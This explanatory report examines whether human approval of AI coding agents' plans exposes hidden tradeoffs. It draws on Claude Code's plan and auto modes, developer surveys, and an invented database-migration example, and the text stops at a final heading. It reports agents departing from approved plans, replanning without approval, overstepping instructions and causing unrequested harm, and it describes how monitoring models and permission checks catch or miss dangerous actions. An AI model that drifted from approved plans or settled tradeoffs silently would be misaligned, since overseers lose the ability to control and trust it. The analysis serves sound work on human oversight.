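# Human approval of AI-generated plans: does reviewing a plan reveal its tradeoffs?

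## What a plan decides and what approving it covers

An AI agent is a program, based on a language model, that uses tools to carry out a task. It might run commands, edit files, fill in web forms or query a database. An agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a user who hands over receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, categorizes the expense and submits it. If the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy.

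Many agents for programming and general computer use write out their steps as a plan and wait for the user to agree before starting. The user's decision to let the agent carry out the plan is called plan approval. Several products have a setting called plan mode, in which the agent may investigate and propose but is instructed not to make changes until the user approves. It is less clear how much the user learns about the choices inside the plan by reviewing it. The agent may have sacrificed safety for speed, or accepted hours of service downtime to lower the bill.

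### Why agents write plans

Plans help the agent itself. During a long task, the model's context (the text it can draw on) fills with error messages and file contents, and a list of steps gives the work some direction. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research agent that repairs software bugs, using four different models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. When the researchers removed the plan, the agents solved fewer problems, and a poor plan hurt performance more than having none. These plans were standing instructions that no user had approved, so the result is evidence about the value of a good plan and only suggests, indirectly, that reviewing plans to catch bad ones is worthwhile.

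A plan gives the user a chance to correct the agent before it changes anything. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, describe plan mode as a way to control the approach, see the edits before the agent makes them, and catch wrong assumptions early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) similarly say that the user can, in principle, verify that the system has understood the request and will follow the right procedure.

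Developers also plan so that they have less to review and repair afterwards. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) report this from interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. One developer said that a problem has many possible solutions and that, in his experience, an agent working alone would settle an important technical matter in one part of a project, lose track of it hours later and settle it differently in another.

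Companies that sell coding agents recommend planning for complex or ambiguous tasks. *Plan Mode*, part of the documentation for Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, recommends a plan for features with several valid approaches and tasks that touch many files, but not for quick or familiar changes. OpenAI's *Best practices* for its coding agent, Codex, recommends one when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. If users follow this advice, most of the plans they are asked to approve will be ones where the agent had to choose among alternatives.

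### Approving a plan and answering a permission prompt

A permission prompt is a request to approve one action, such as a single command. Agents handle these prompts separately from plans. Codex has a separate setting for when the agent must ask before running a command. In xAI's coding agent, according to the company's *Plan Mode* documentation, a user who has turned on automatic approval of actions still gets the plan to review. The separation is incomplete, because xAI warns that plan mode blocks the agent's editing tools but not the command line, so a command can still write to a file during planning.

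Approving a permission prompt covers one immediate command, while approving a plan covers the order of the steps, the scope of the work, the spending it implies and whatever the agent left out. Approving a plan can also change how much the user sees afterwards. According to Anthropic's documentation, approving a plan in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, switches the session to another permission setting. One of the choices is auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, checks actions before they run. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal, and a user who approves a plan there may read little else before the result.

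Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out permission prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. The respondents were describing their own habits, and the researchers did not intend the sample to be representative.

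A local choice is one that a person can judge from a single step, such as the name of a new table or whether a command deletes the right folder. A global tradeoff is a choice between competing goods, settled by the plan's order, scope, budget and omissions as a whole. Because these tradeoffs need not appear in any single step, even a reader who studied every prompt would miss some of them.

### An invented example: moving a database

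The following case and its prices are invented. A company that runs an online shop asks its agent to "move our customer records to the new database". Two plans would work.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Back up the old database | Back up the old database |
| Step 2 | Create the tables in the new database | Create the tables in the new database |
| Step 3 | Copy the records while the site runs | Put the site into maintenance mode |
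| Step 4 | Synchronise the changes customers made during the copying | Copy the records |
| Step 5 | Switch the site to the new database | Switch the site to the new database |
| Step 6 | Compare the record counts | Compare the record counts and reopen the site |
| Cost | $900 | $200 |
| Downtime | None | Four hours |

Plan A costs more because someone has to build and test the synchronisation, and the company pays for two running databases in the meantime, but customers notice nothing. Plan B avoids these costs but closes the shop for four hours.

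Most of the steps are the same, but A copies the records while the site is open, and B closes the site first. Each step of B looks proper on its own. A backup is good practice, and comparing the counts at the end is sensible. Maintenance mode, which shows visitors a notice asking them to come back later, keeps customers from changing a record while the agent is copying it, so a reader may well take that step for a sign of care.

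Which plan is better depends on what an hour of downtime costs the company. Call that amount *d*. Plan A costs $900 in all, and Plan B costs $200 plus four hours at *d* dollars each. B is the better plan only if

200 + 4*d* < 900, which means 4*d* < 700, or *d* < 175.

The plans therefore break even when an hour offline costs $700 / 4 = $175. The text of Plan B is the same for a shop that loses $1,000 an hour offline and for a small internal tool that loses perhaps $20. For the shop, B costs $4,200 in total, and approving it wastes $3,300 compared with A. For the tool, B costs $280, and approving A would waste $620.

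Among other things, the sums leave out the fact that an hour of downtime costs less on a Sunday night than on a Friday afternoon, and that synchronisation can fail in ways that a plain copy cannot. Including these details would raise or lower the $175 figure, but the company would still have to weigh money against downtime.

Suppose the agent presents only the six steps of Plan B. The reviewer, meaning the user while reading the plan and deciding on it, sees neither Plan A nor a figure for the downtime, and so can't calculate that B saves $700 for four hours of downtime. Only the company can supply the value of an hour, and nothing in the six steps gives the reviewer a reason to look it up. A database engineer would probably think of copying a live system anyway and could guess the hours from the number of records, and so could make the comparison from experience.

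Permission prompts would not fix this. The command that closes the site might well trigger one, but the user would then be deciding only whether to close the site, not whether saving $700 is worth closing it for four hours.

Omissions are even harder to see. Neither plan includes a rehearsal on a copy of the data or a tested way to return to the old database if the new one fails. Leaving these steps out saves money but accepts a risk, and neither plan mentions that choice, so the reviewer has nothing in the text to object to.

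### Four conditions for approval to work as a check

For approval to check a global tradeoff, four things have to hold. The breakdown is this report's own and not an established scheme.

1. The tradeoff appears in the plan, or the reviewer can infer it from what appears there.
2. The reviewer notices it.
3. The reviewer can judge it.
4. The agent keeps to what the reviewer approved.

A tradeoff can be missing from the plan because nobody raised it. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* that a short request leaves out most of what matters, and agents silently fill in the rest. One remedy is for the agent to ask the user clarifying questions before or while it writes the plan. In the spreadsheet tool that Kumar and colleagues built, if the user skips a question that the agent needs answered, the agent makes an assumption and includes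 it in the plan. "The site may be offline for four hours" would be an assumption of this sort.

Reviewers can miss a tradeoff even when the plan states it. Ghosh and colleagues warn that users may accept a plan uncritically when it looks coherent and plausible. This is a form of overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or unsuitable. In an experiment with 248 people, described below, reviewers did miss flaws in plans.

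A reviewer who notices the closure may still not know whether it is worth $700. The reviewer may be a developer, while the sales department has the figure for lost orders. Or the reviewer may know the value of an hour but not whether four hours is a realistic estimate. Ghosh and colleagues observe that a plan shifts the user's work from verifying an outcome to assessing whether the approach was right in the first place, which they consider the demanding kind of judgment.

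The last condition concerns what happens after approval. In practice a plan is advisory and nothing enforces it, as Liu and colleagues put it, and its influence may fade as the context fills up. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that agents in a generic planning setup followed their declared structure less closely as plans grew longer. Suppose the company approves Plan A and the synchronisation then fails. The agent might close the site and copy the records again. This replanning, a change to the plan after execution has begun, would turn Plan A into Plan B without anyone having approved B. Developers seem aware of the general danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested wanted it to check in when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others. Yet several of the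 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done.

Moderate losses at each point add up. Take 100 plans that each contain a global tradeoff, with the following probabilities, which are again invented. Half of the plans let the reader see the tradeoff (0.5). In half of those, the reviewer notices it (0.5). Of the reviewers who notice, 80% can judge it (0.8), and in 90% of the remaining cases the agent keeps to what the reviewer approved (0.9). Each probability applies only to the cases that survived the one before, so

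0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Approval works as a check on 18 plans out of 100. The other 82 can still end well, because some agents will have picked the right side of the tradeoff by luck, as with Plan B for the internal tool, but approval did not cause those good choices.

The factors also affect each other. If agents described tradeoffs in 90% of plans and nothing else changed, the result would rise from 0.18 to 0.32. But the descriptions would also make plans longer, and if the share of reviewers who notice them then fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the result would be only 0.19.

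Multiplying published figures would not give a valid estimate of this product, because each factor has to come from the cases that passed the previous one, with the same people, tasks and definitions, and separate studies do not provide that. For example, the 64% in the survey by Wu and colleagues is a share of developers, not of plans or actions, and the compliance scores in *From Plan to Action* describe bug repairs under standing instructions that no user reviewed.

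### The case for reviewing plans

Plan review happens before the company incurs any costs, so in the example, a reviewer can object to Plan B at the start by typing a sentence. Suppose an hour of downtime costs the company $300. Plan B would then cost $1,400 and Plan A $900, so the objection would save $500. If the reviewer objects two hours into the closure instead, the company has already spent the $200. Finishing B would take two more hours and cost $600, while reopening the site and starting again with A would cost $900. The company should therefore finish B, even though the reviewer is right that A was the better plan.

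Practical experience also suggests this. When an agent has built the wrong thing, Cursor advises users to revert the changes, refine the plan and run it again, which it says is often faster than fixing an agent mid-task. Cursor offers no measurements, but one developer in the Microsoft interviews similarly reported that an agent he tried to redirect did not get back on track, and he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

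A plan is also the only place where the user can see the agent's whole approach. Permission prompts show only parts of it. The finished work shows the result but may not show how the agent reached it, since the customer records in the new database look the same after A as after B. Wu and colleagues make a related point about code, where an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the result.

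Users also seem to care about the plan as a whole. Plan mode moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, which is where Anthropic says users most want to exercise judgment. Anthropic is describing its own product and gives no figures, but outside evidence from the survey by Wu and colleagues supports its claim. Developers stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Planning was also the activity in which the fewest respondents (34%) gave their agents a high degree of autonomy.

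### The case against

By the time someone reviews a plan, the agent has already chosen between alternatives. Kasibatla and colleagues illustrate this with a programmer who is building a website for a scientific conference and asks an agent to add rules about who may see what. The agent returns a long document, and one line in it hides the paper reviewers' identities from the authors, which is single-blind review. The programmer would have preferred double-blind review, which also hides the authors' identities from the reviewers. But the line is reasonable and accepting the whole plan is easiest, so the programmer accepts it without realising there was a decision to make. As in the database case, the plan contains a sensible step and doesn't mention the alternative. The scenario is made up, and the researchers use it to introduce their own tool, which presents each such decision to the user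 as a separate yes-or-no question.

When a plan presents only option B, the reviewer decides whether to approve B instead of choosing between A and B. Approving is easier than rejecting, because it takes a keystroke, while rejecting means explaining what is wrong, waiting, and reading another plan. The reviewer also can't tell from the plan whether the agent compared the two options and dropped A or never considered A.

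Users don't have to accept a plan as written. Cursor lets them edit it, xAI lets them comment on single lines, and anyone can type "could we do this without closing the site?" But a person who types that question already suspects that the site could stay open. Editing works well for faults the reader can see, such as an unnecessary step or a wrong file name. It helps much less when the plan omits an option.

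The timing of plan review is hard to improve on. The problem is with plans that present a single option and leave out its tradeoffs, which the agent could include. Plan B could add that the site will be closed for about four hours and that a version without downtime would cost about $700 more. The reviewer would then need to know only how much an hour of being open is worth, which is the one number the agent could not have supplied.

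## Claude Code's plan mode: what the user sees and what approval allows

The company behind an agent tells it how to write plans, and those instructions partly determine whether a plan mentions a four-hour closure or the $700 that would avoid it. Anthropic's instructions to Claude Code's model are fairly easy to find, because developers extract them from the published program and post copies. Anthropic also documents how a user enters plan mode, what the approval screen offers and how much supervision remains after the user approves a plan.

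### From the request to a finished plan

Sessions don't normally start in plan mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user enters it by typing "/plan" before a request or by pressing Shift+Tab, which cycles through the permission modes and takes three presses from auto mode. A team can also make plan mode the default for a project. The programmer Armin Ronacher examined the implementation in December 2025 and found that the model can also switch plan mode on by itself (*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*).

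Claude then reads files and runs commands to explore the code, but Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Where auto mode is available, the second model also checks the exploratory commands by default, so the user may have nothing to do until the plan appears.

The block doesn't apply in sessions where the user has the option to switch off nearly all permission checks, which Anthropic calls bypassing permissions and Ronacher calls YOLO mode. The model still has instructions to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts goes through. Ronacher, a committed YOLO user, had assumed that plan mode would make the tools read-only. He found that the editing tools were still available and that the model received recurring reminders that it was in read-only mode. The exception could matter in many sessions, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)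 reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those sessions involve planning.

The model writes its plan into a file, the only one it may change at this stage. Ronacher found that the file is ordinary text with no fixed fields, so the format doesn't require the model to include a cost, a duration or an option it rejected. When the model signals that it has finished, Claude Code displays the file's contents. After approval the model works from that same file, so the reviewer sees the agent's actual instructions rather than a summary.

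Pressing Ctrl+G opens the plan in a text editor, where the user can change it before work begins. The shop owner in the invented example could replace the step that closes the site with "copy the records while the site runs". But copying a live database also requires synchronising the changes customers make during the copy, and the edited plan would lack that step. Sending the plan back with a comment is probably safer for any change larger than correcting a file name.

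### Only the recommended approach

In the version Ronacher read, Anthropic had the model work through four phases: understand the request, design an approach, review it against what the user wanted, and write the final plan. The instructions for the last phase included the line "Include only your recommended approach, not all alternatives". The model also had to keep the plan file concise enough to scan quickly but detailed enough to carry out.

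A model that followed these instructions for the shop would produce a plan much like the six steps of Plan B. It would leave out Plan A, even if it had considered that plan carefully, because Anthropic had asked it to omit alternatives.

The instructions give no reason, but there are sensible ones. People are more likely to read a short plan. The model also has to work from the file after approval, and a description of a rejected approach could confuse it partway through the job. Still, one line about a version without downtime would hardly slow down the user or the model.

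The line still appears word for word in *System Reminder*, an unofficial copy of the prompt in version 2.1.63 of Claude Code. By then Anthropic had also told the model to open the plan with the context of the change (the problem behind it, what prompted it and the intended outcome) and to end with how to test the result. For the shop, the plan might open by explaining that the old database is running out of room and end with a step to compare the record counts. A reader would learn why the company is moving its records and how it will check that the move worked, but not what it gives up by moving them this way.

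The design phase in the same copy makes the omission more striking. For a complex task, the model may start several planning agents that look at the problem from different perspectives. Anthropic's examples are simplicity, performance and maintainability for a new feature, and root cause, workaround and prevention for a bug. These perspectives correspond closely to global tradeoffs. One agent could draft Plan A and another Plan B, and the main model could compare them, but the user would then receive only the chosen plan, without the comparison they need to review it. This won't happen on every task, since the default is to start at least one planning agent and to use several only where different perspectives would help.

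It is less certain that the line was still in use in the summer of 2026. *Claude Code System Prompts*, a collection that the software company Piebald extracts from each release, still lists a prompt for "phase four of plan mode" in version 2.1.186, dated June 22, 2026, but its overview gives only the prompt's name and length. Anthropic changes its prompts often, and its documentation already refers to version 2.1.261.

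An instruction also doesn't determine exactly what the model writes. Developers' plans vary a good deal, as a collection discussed in the next section shows, and Anthropic's teaching material includes a sample plan with a section on risks. The sample is for a web page where customers check the status of their claims. The one risk it lists is that the service behind the page accepts only 50 requests per second, so the page must cache, meaning store recent answers and reuse them. As a result, a customer may see an outdated status. A developer will probably infer this from the word "cache", but a manager in the claims department, who would have to deal with the resulting phone calls, may not.

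### Questions during planning

The model can also ask the user about a tradeoff while it is still planning. Under the prompt copied from version 2.1.63, the model should not make large assumptions about what the user wants, and should use the question tool only to clarify requirements and choose between approaches. A second prompt from that version, the iterative *System Reminder*, describes planning as pair work in which the model explores the code, writes down its findings as it goes, and asks the user about decisions it can't make alone.

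For the shop, a question would be better than a line in the finished plan. The owner could skim past the line, but would have to answer "Should the site stay open during the move, for about $700 more?" The question would also come before the model had written a plan around one of the options.

But Claude Code will present a question only if the model identifies the decision as the user's to make. If the model treats maintenance mode as a routine precaution, no question will appear, and the final plan will include the closure without mentioning the alternative.

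A user who wants the comparison can choose to keep planning and type "which approaches did you reject, and what were the drawbacks of each?", which takes a few seconds. The user doesn't have to suspect a particular omission to ask this, as they would to ask about keeping the site open. The model may give a plausible answer about options it never seriously considered, but even that answer would show the owner Plan A.

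### What a yes switches on

When the plan is ready, the user sees a prompt with three choices, which the Anthropic documentation describes as follows.

| Choice | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Yes, and use auto mode | Claude starts work, and a second model checks actions in place of the user |
| Yes, manually approve edits | Claude starts work, and the user reviews each edit |
| No, keep planning | Claude stays in plan mode, and the user tells it what to change |

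If auto mode isn't available, the first choice approves the plan and accepts edits automatically. If the user started the session with permissions bypassed, the first choice approves the plan and turns off further prompts for the session. An optional setting adds a choice that approves the plan and clears the material Claude gathered while planning.

When users approve a plan, they therefore decide both whether the plan is right and how closely they want to follow the work. A user may be satisfied with an approach and still want to watch it being carried out. The second choice allows that, but the user must then review every edit. The screen has no choice for "go ahead, but stop before you close the site".

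The user can type such a condition. In auto mode, if the user has told Claude to wait for a review before deploying, the second model treats this as a reason to block a deployment until the user lifts the condition, even if Claude thinks it has been met. However, the condition exists only in the conversation, and Claude Code may lose it when it condenses a long session to save space. Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings for users who need a firm guarantee.

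A user who approves a plan and chooses auto mode shouldn't expect many questions. Anthropic says auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", although Claude still asks when the user's request or a skill (a saved set of instructions) explicitly relies on it. Piebald's list of prompts from June 2026 includes a reminder to this effect and another that tells the agent to finish agreed tasks without unnecessary reconfirmation. These instructions make sense for someone who has approved a good plan and stepped away, but they are a problem if the plan left a tradeoff open, because they encourage the model to settle it without asking the user.

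So for ordinary programming, the plan can be the last thing a person routinely checks before the work is done. Users can still set rules that force a prompt for particular actions, and certain drastic deletions get extra scrutiny. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user if the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Moving the shop's database might trigger one of these, since auto mode blocks production migrations by default. The owner could then get a second look at the plan, but only because changing a live system is risky. The second model checks for actions that are destructive or go beyond the request, and a four-hour closure that was in the plan is neither. It doesn't judge whether saving $700 is worth the closure. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, so the owner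 would do better to choose manual approval here.

### Auto mode becomes the default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Users who had set a different default could keep it. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider had to turn auto mode on themselves, although Anthropic planned to change this within about a month. In an update dated October 22, Anthropic said it would roll out the change to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and would email Enterprise administrators before auto mode became the default for their organisations.

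Under the new default, a user on one of the affected plans who skips planning may not be asked for approval before Claude edits files. Planning adds one decision at the start, and picking the first choice on the screen then returns the user to auto mode.

Anthropic's main argument is that people had stopped reading permission prompts. Users approve 97% of them, and an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so one would expect even careful users to approve most of them. To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic needed a case where it knew the right answer.

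It therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did no harm, because only the text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that auto mode allowed, so both caught 137 and neither caught 110. The testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

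The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been quicker to approve actions than a developer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also reports data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the sessions, and people may choose auto mode for different kinds of work. Even so, the result is consistent with the one from the testers.

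Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. When the company tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, that version missed 17% of them.

For plan review, the fall from 17% to 5% is probably the most useful finding. It suggests that people have limited attention for approvals, so a user who approves one plan instead of 50 commands may be able to give it more attention. But the testers only had to recognise a dangerous command from its own text, which is a local choice, and 86% of them still failed. Plan B contains no dangerous command to recognise. The study didn't include any plans, so we can only guess how much a fresh reader would see in one.

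### What the 39% can show

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

The figure is evidence that not everyone approves plans out of habit. If they did, the rate would be close to the one for permission prompts. Users clearly respond to many plans, and they must have read at least part of a plan to respond to it.

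A user who says no to a permission prompt is usually refusing an action, but one who says no to a plan may only want a change. The only way to reject a plan is to choose "keep planning", which is also how the user asks Claude to revise it. A user who likes the whole plan but wants a different file name will choose the same option as one who thinks the plan is terrible, and both count as rejections. A user who opens the plan with Ctrl+G, rewrites half of it and approves the result presumably counts as an acceptance.

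People who use plan mode also tend to expect a few rounds of revision. Anthropic recommends the mode as a way to avoid solving the wrong problem, so its users will often be unsure whether Claude has understood them. *Claude Code Planning Mode Posture Is Off Balance*, a post on a developer's blog, warns that most plans will need several turns of clarification. For these users, sending back a first draft is a normal part of planning. The model can also start plan mode by itself, so some plans go to people who hadn't asked for one, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how those plans affect the average.

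The 39% is hard to convert into a share of tasks because users can reject a task's plan more than once. Suppose 100 tasks each end with an approved plan. For rejections to make up 39% of all decisions, there must be about 64 of them, since 64 / (64 + 100) = 0.39. Users could have sent the plan back once in each of 64 tasks, which is 64% of tasks, or four times in each of 16 tasks, which is only 16%.

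The larger difficulty with the 39% rejection rate is that nobody knows how many of the plans deserved rejection. In the study with testers, every planted command was dangerous, so the 13.6% measures how often people caught a real problem. But users could reject 39% of plans without noticing any tradeoffs. If 100 plans each had an unstated tradeoff like the closure of the shop, users could send back 39 over file names and missing tests and approve the other 61. Anthropic's post doesn't give the reasons for the rejections, the period covered, or the number of plans behind the figure.

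Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. The contrast between 39% and 3% supports the idea that users can stop reading permission prompts without much loss, because they pay attention when it matters. The figures may still be right, and Anthropic has better data on this than anyone else. The evidence would be more convincing if Anthropic published a sample of what users typed after "No, keep planning". A few hundred comments would show how many people object to the approach itself, and how many of those mention a drawback the plan left out.

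### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Claude Code usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners.

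Anthropic interprets the two trends to mean that beginners have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Part of the difference may come from who keeps using the product, since people uncomfortable with automatic approval might quit long before their 750th session.

Interrupting works for faults that users can see in time. The most common reason for an interruption, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Users may not notice a bad tradeoff that early. Plan B runs as intended, and by the time the shop owner notices the missing orders, the site has been closed for an hour or two. These users also let more than 90% of work steps run without interrupting, so the plan may matter more for them than for a beginner who still sees every command.

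On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, which shows the user a tradeoff. These figures date from before auto mode became the default. Auto mode discourages clarifying questions, so such pauses could become rarer, but Anthropic hasn't published a comparison.

### Is a special mode worth having?

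Ronacher plans with Claude without using plan mode. He has Claude ask him questions, answers them in a text editor, and goes back and forth until he is reasonably happy with the resulting document. He prefers this because it gives him a file he can see, review and change before acting on it, whereas Claude Code keeps its plan in a folder where he would never come across it. He found that plan mode was mainly a rather short prompt with some interface around it, which was less than he had expected.

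His method also helps reveal tradeoffs, though he doesn't mention this. He answers questions as the document is developed, so he considers the choices before they become steps, whereas in plan mode the user may see only the steps.

Anthropic has since made the plan easier to access, or at least documents ways to do so. Ctrl+G opens it in an editor. In Ultraplan, which Anthropic (2026) describes as plan mode in the cloud, users can comment on individual sections in a web browser and ask for revisions before deciding where the work should run. These features address much of the complaint about visibility, though users still join in after Claude has written a draft.

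People who value plan mode point to its guaranteed pause for review. Ronacher himself grants that he can't easily reproduce the approval screen with a prompt. Anthropic's teaching material stresses that the review comes before Claude writes any code, and adds that a record remains of the plan, its revisions and who accepted it. A company may want that record so that, if the shop loses a day's orders, it can find out who agreed to close the site, though the record won't show that anyone offered them an alternative.

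Tane (2026), in *How I Use Claude Code*, is stricter than either. After about nine months with Claude Code as his main tool, he never lets it write code until he has reviewed and approved a written plan. He says this rule saves effort and keeps him in control. He contrasts his routine with that of developers who "sometimes use plan mode", so his account supports written plans in general rather than Anthropic's plan mode in particular.

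A more basic objection is that reviewing a plan can make the result worse. In *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, Kellogg (2026) describes what he calls a caricature, in which an agent offers to add one impressive technology after another, including end-to-end encryption and software for running a program across many machines, and the user is delighted with all of it. He argues that a developer who would never split a small program into five services by hand may happily approve the idea when an agent does the work, because there seems to be no downside.

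Kellogg offers no measurements, but his example describes a global tradeoff that plan review handles badly. Each addition sounds like an improvement, and approving it has no immediate downside, but together the additions make the system harder to understand and maintain. A reviewer could approve every line of such a plan and still end up with a system that nobody would have asked for.

### Plan modes in other tools

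In Cursor and xAI's agent, as in Claude Code, users can correct what is in a plan, but the agent decides whether to list approaches it rejected.

OpenAI's Codex may go further at an earlier stage. *Plan prompt (#9877)*, a text in a code repository that appears to derive from Codex, tells the agent to let the user choose whenever several reasonable approaches have meaningful tradeoffs, even if the agent could assume a default. The agent should offer two to four mutually exclusive options and recommend one, unless the user has said something like "use your best judgement" or asked for whatever is simplest. A later text from the same repository, *plan prompt (#9975)*, makes the mode stricter. If the user asks the agent to do the work while it is still planning, the agent must treat this as a request to plan that work. Since the repository is a copy, OpenAI's current wording may differ.

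In the shop example, an agent with the first of these prompts should ask the owner about the closure and show Plan A and Plan B side by side. This prompt is clearer than Anthropic's general advice against large assumptions because it lists tradeoffs as a reason to ask. But the agent still has to notice that there are two reasonable ways to move the database. If the owner doesn't answer, the agent goes ahead with the option it recommended.

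## What developers' written plans contain and how developers question them

The prompts from Anthropic and OpenAI show what the companies want a plan to contain. Some of the plans that agents and developers write are public because developers occasionally save them alongside their code. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched for these plans on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

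### Eighty-five plans from ten projects

The researchers began with 36,710 projects that were large, old and active enough to count as properly engineered software. On May 14, 2026, they searched each project for text files in three folders, named after the tools Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Gemini. They found 85 plans in ten projects: 72 in Cursor's folder, 13 in Claude Code's and none in Gemini's.

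Of the 85 plans in the collection, 66 came from Salesforce's extensions for the code editor VS Code, and one developer contributed 67 across two Salesforce projects. The study's percentages therefore mostly describe one person's habits.

The plans ran from 14 to 901 lines, with an average of 178 lines or 876 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about three and a half minutes to read an average plan and 21 minutes to read the plan with the most words, which had 5,227.

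Two of the researchers independently read the text under each main heading in the plans and assigned it to a category. They agreed on 77% of the headings and settled the rest through discussion. The table shows how many plans had at least one section in each category.

| Kind of section | Plans (of 85) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation steps | 54 | 64% |
| Files and locations | 46 | 54% |
| Testing and validation | 40 | 47% |
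| Project context | 29 | 34% |
| Architecture and design | 26 | 31% |
| Design constraints and decisions | 21 | 25% |
| Tooling and build configuration | 20 | 24% |
| Analysis and findings | 18 | 21% |
| Task breakdown | 13 | 15% |

The three most common kinds of section cover what the agent should do, where to do it and how to check the result. Abubakar and colleagues recommend that planning tools include these three by default, and that developers treat a plan without one of them as underspecified. This is a sensible test of whether an agent could carry out a plan, but Plan B from the shop example already has steps and a final comparison of record counts, so it would pass once the agent added a few file names. The researchers also leave open whether saved plans improve the work at all, so even the common sections may not be useful.

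### No count of alternatives or risks

None of the nine categories is for alternatives, reasons, risks or non-goals (things the agent should deliberately leave undone), so we can't tell from the study how often plans include them. The closest category is design constraints and decisions, which appears in 21 plans and covers the boundaries an agent should respect. The architecture and design category, which appears in 26 plans, includes some design choices.

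The 25% may overstate how many plans reveal a tradeoff, because a plan can record a decision without mentioning the alternative, as Plan B does. It may also understate the number, because an agent can mention a rejected option in the middle of an implementation step, where a count of sections would miss it. Non-goals could be in the sections on a plan's goal and scope, which the researchers labelled but left out of their table.

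The method also made unusual sections hard to see, because the researchers built their categories from headings that recurred in at least two projects. If one developer had used the heading "Alternatives considered" in every plan, that heading alone wouldn't have produced a category, and the sections would presumably have ended up in a broader one. But sections on constraints and decisions appeared in seven of the ten projects, as many as had sections on files and locations, so writing down at least some decisions isn't just the habit of one Salesforce developer.

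The researchers also gave each plan one label for its main purpose. The largest group was refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and migration, with 20 plans, followed by testing and new features, with 12 each. They found no plan devoted to clarifying requirements or exploring designs, but a migration plan that briefly compared two designs would still count only as a migration plan.

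Developers may do this exploring before the plan exists. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) examines the writings of four early adopters from 2025, including Ronacher. All four settled the purpose, constraints and success criteria before delegating anything. Their agents could suggest alternatives, but the developers made the architectural decisions. A developer who works this way already knows the options when the plan arrives and doesn't need the plan to repeat them, but a colleague who opens the file six months later lacks that background.

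This division of labour is changing. Ververs and colleagues also surveyed 242 developers in August and September 2026, and found that regular users of coding agents now shared one task with the agents that early adopters had kept for themselves. The researchers attribute this change to the agents' better planning. They recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and most respondents worked in Germany, so the survey gives only a rough idea of the trend. But if agents do more of the planning, reviewers will more often review choices they didn't make.

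One of the 85 plans moves the automated tests for W3 Total Cache, an add-on for WordPress websites, from one testing service to another. The developers retire the old service only after confirming that the new one works. This takes longer than switching at once, but the project always has working tests. As with Plan A for the shop, the developers accept extra work to avoid an interruption. A reader who knows about testing services could infer this tradeoff from the order of the steps, even if the plan didn't explain it.

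### What saved plans can't show

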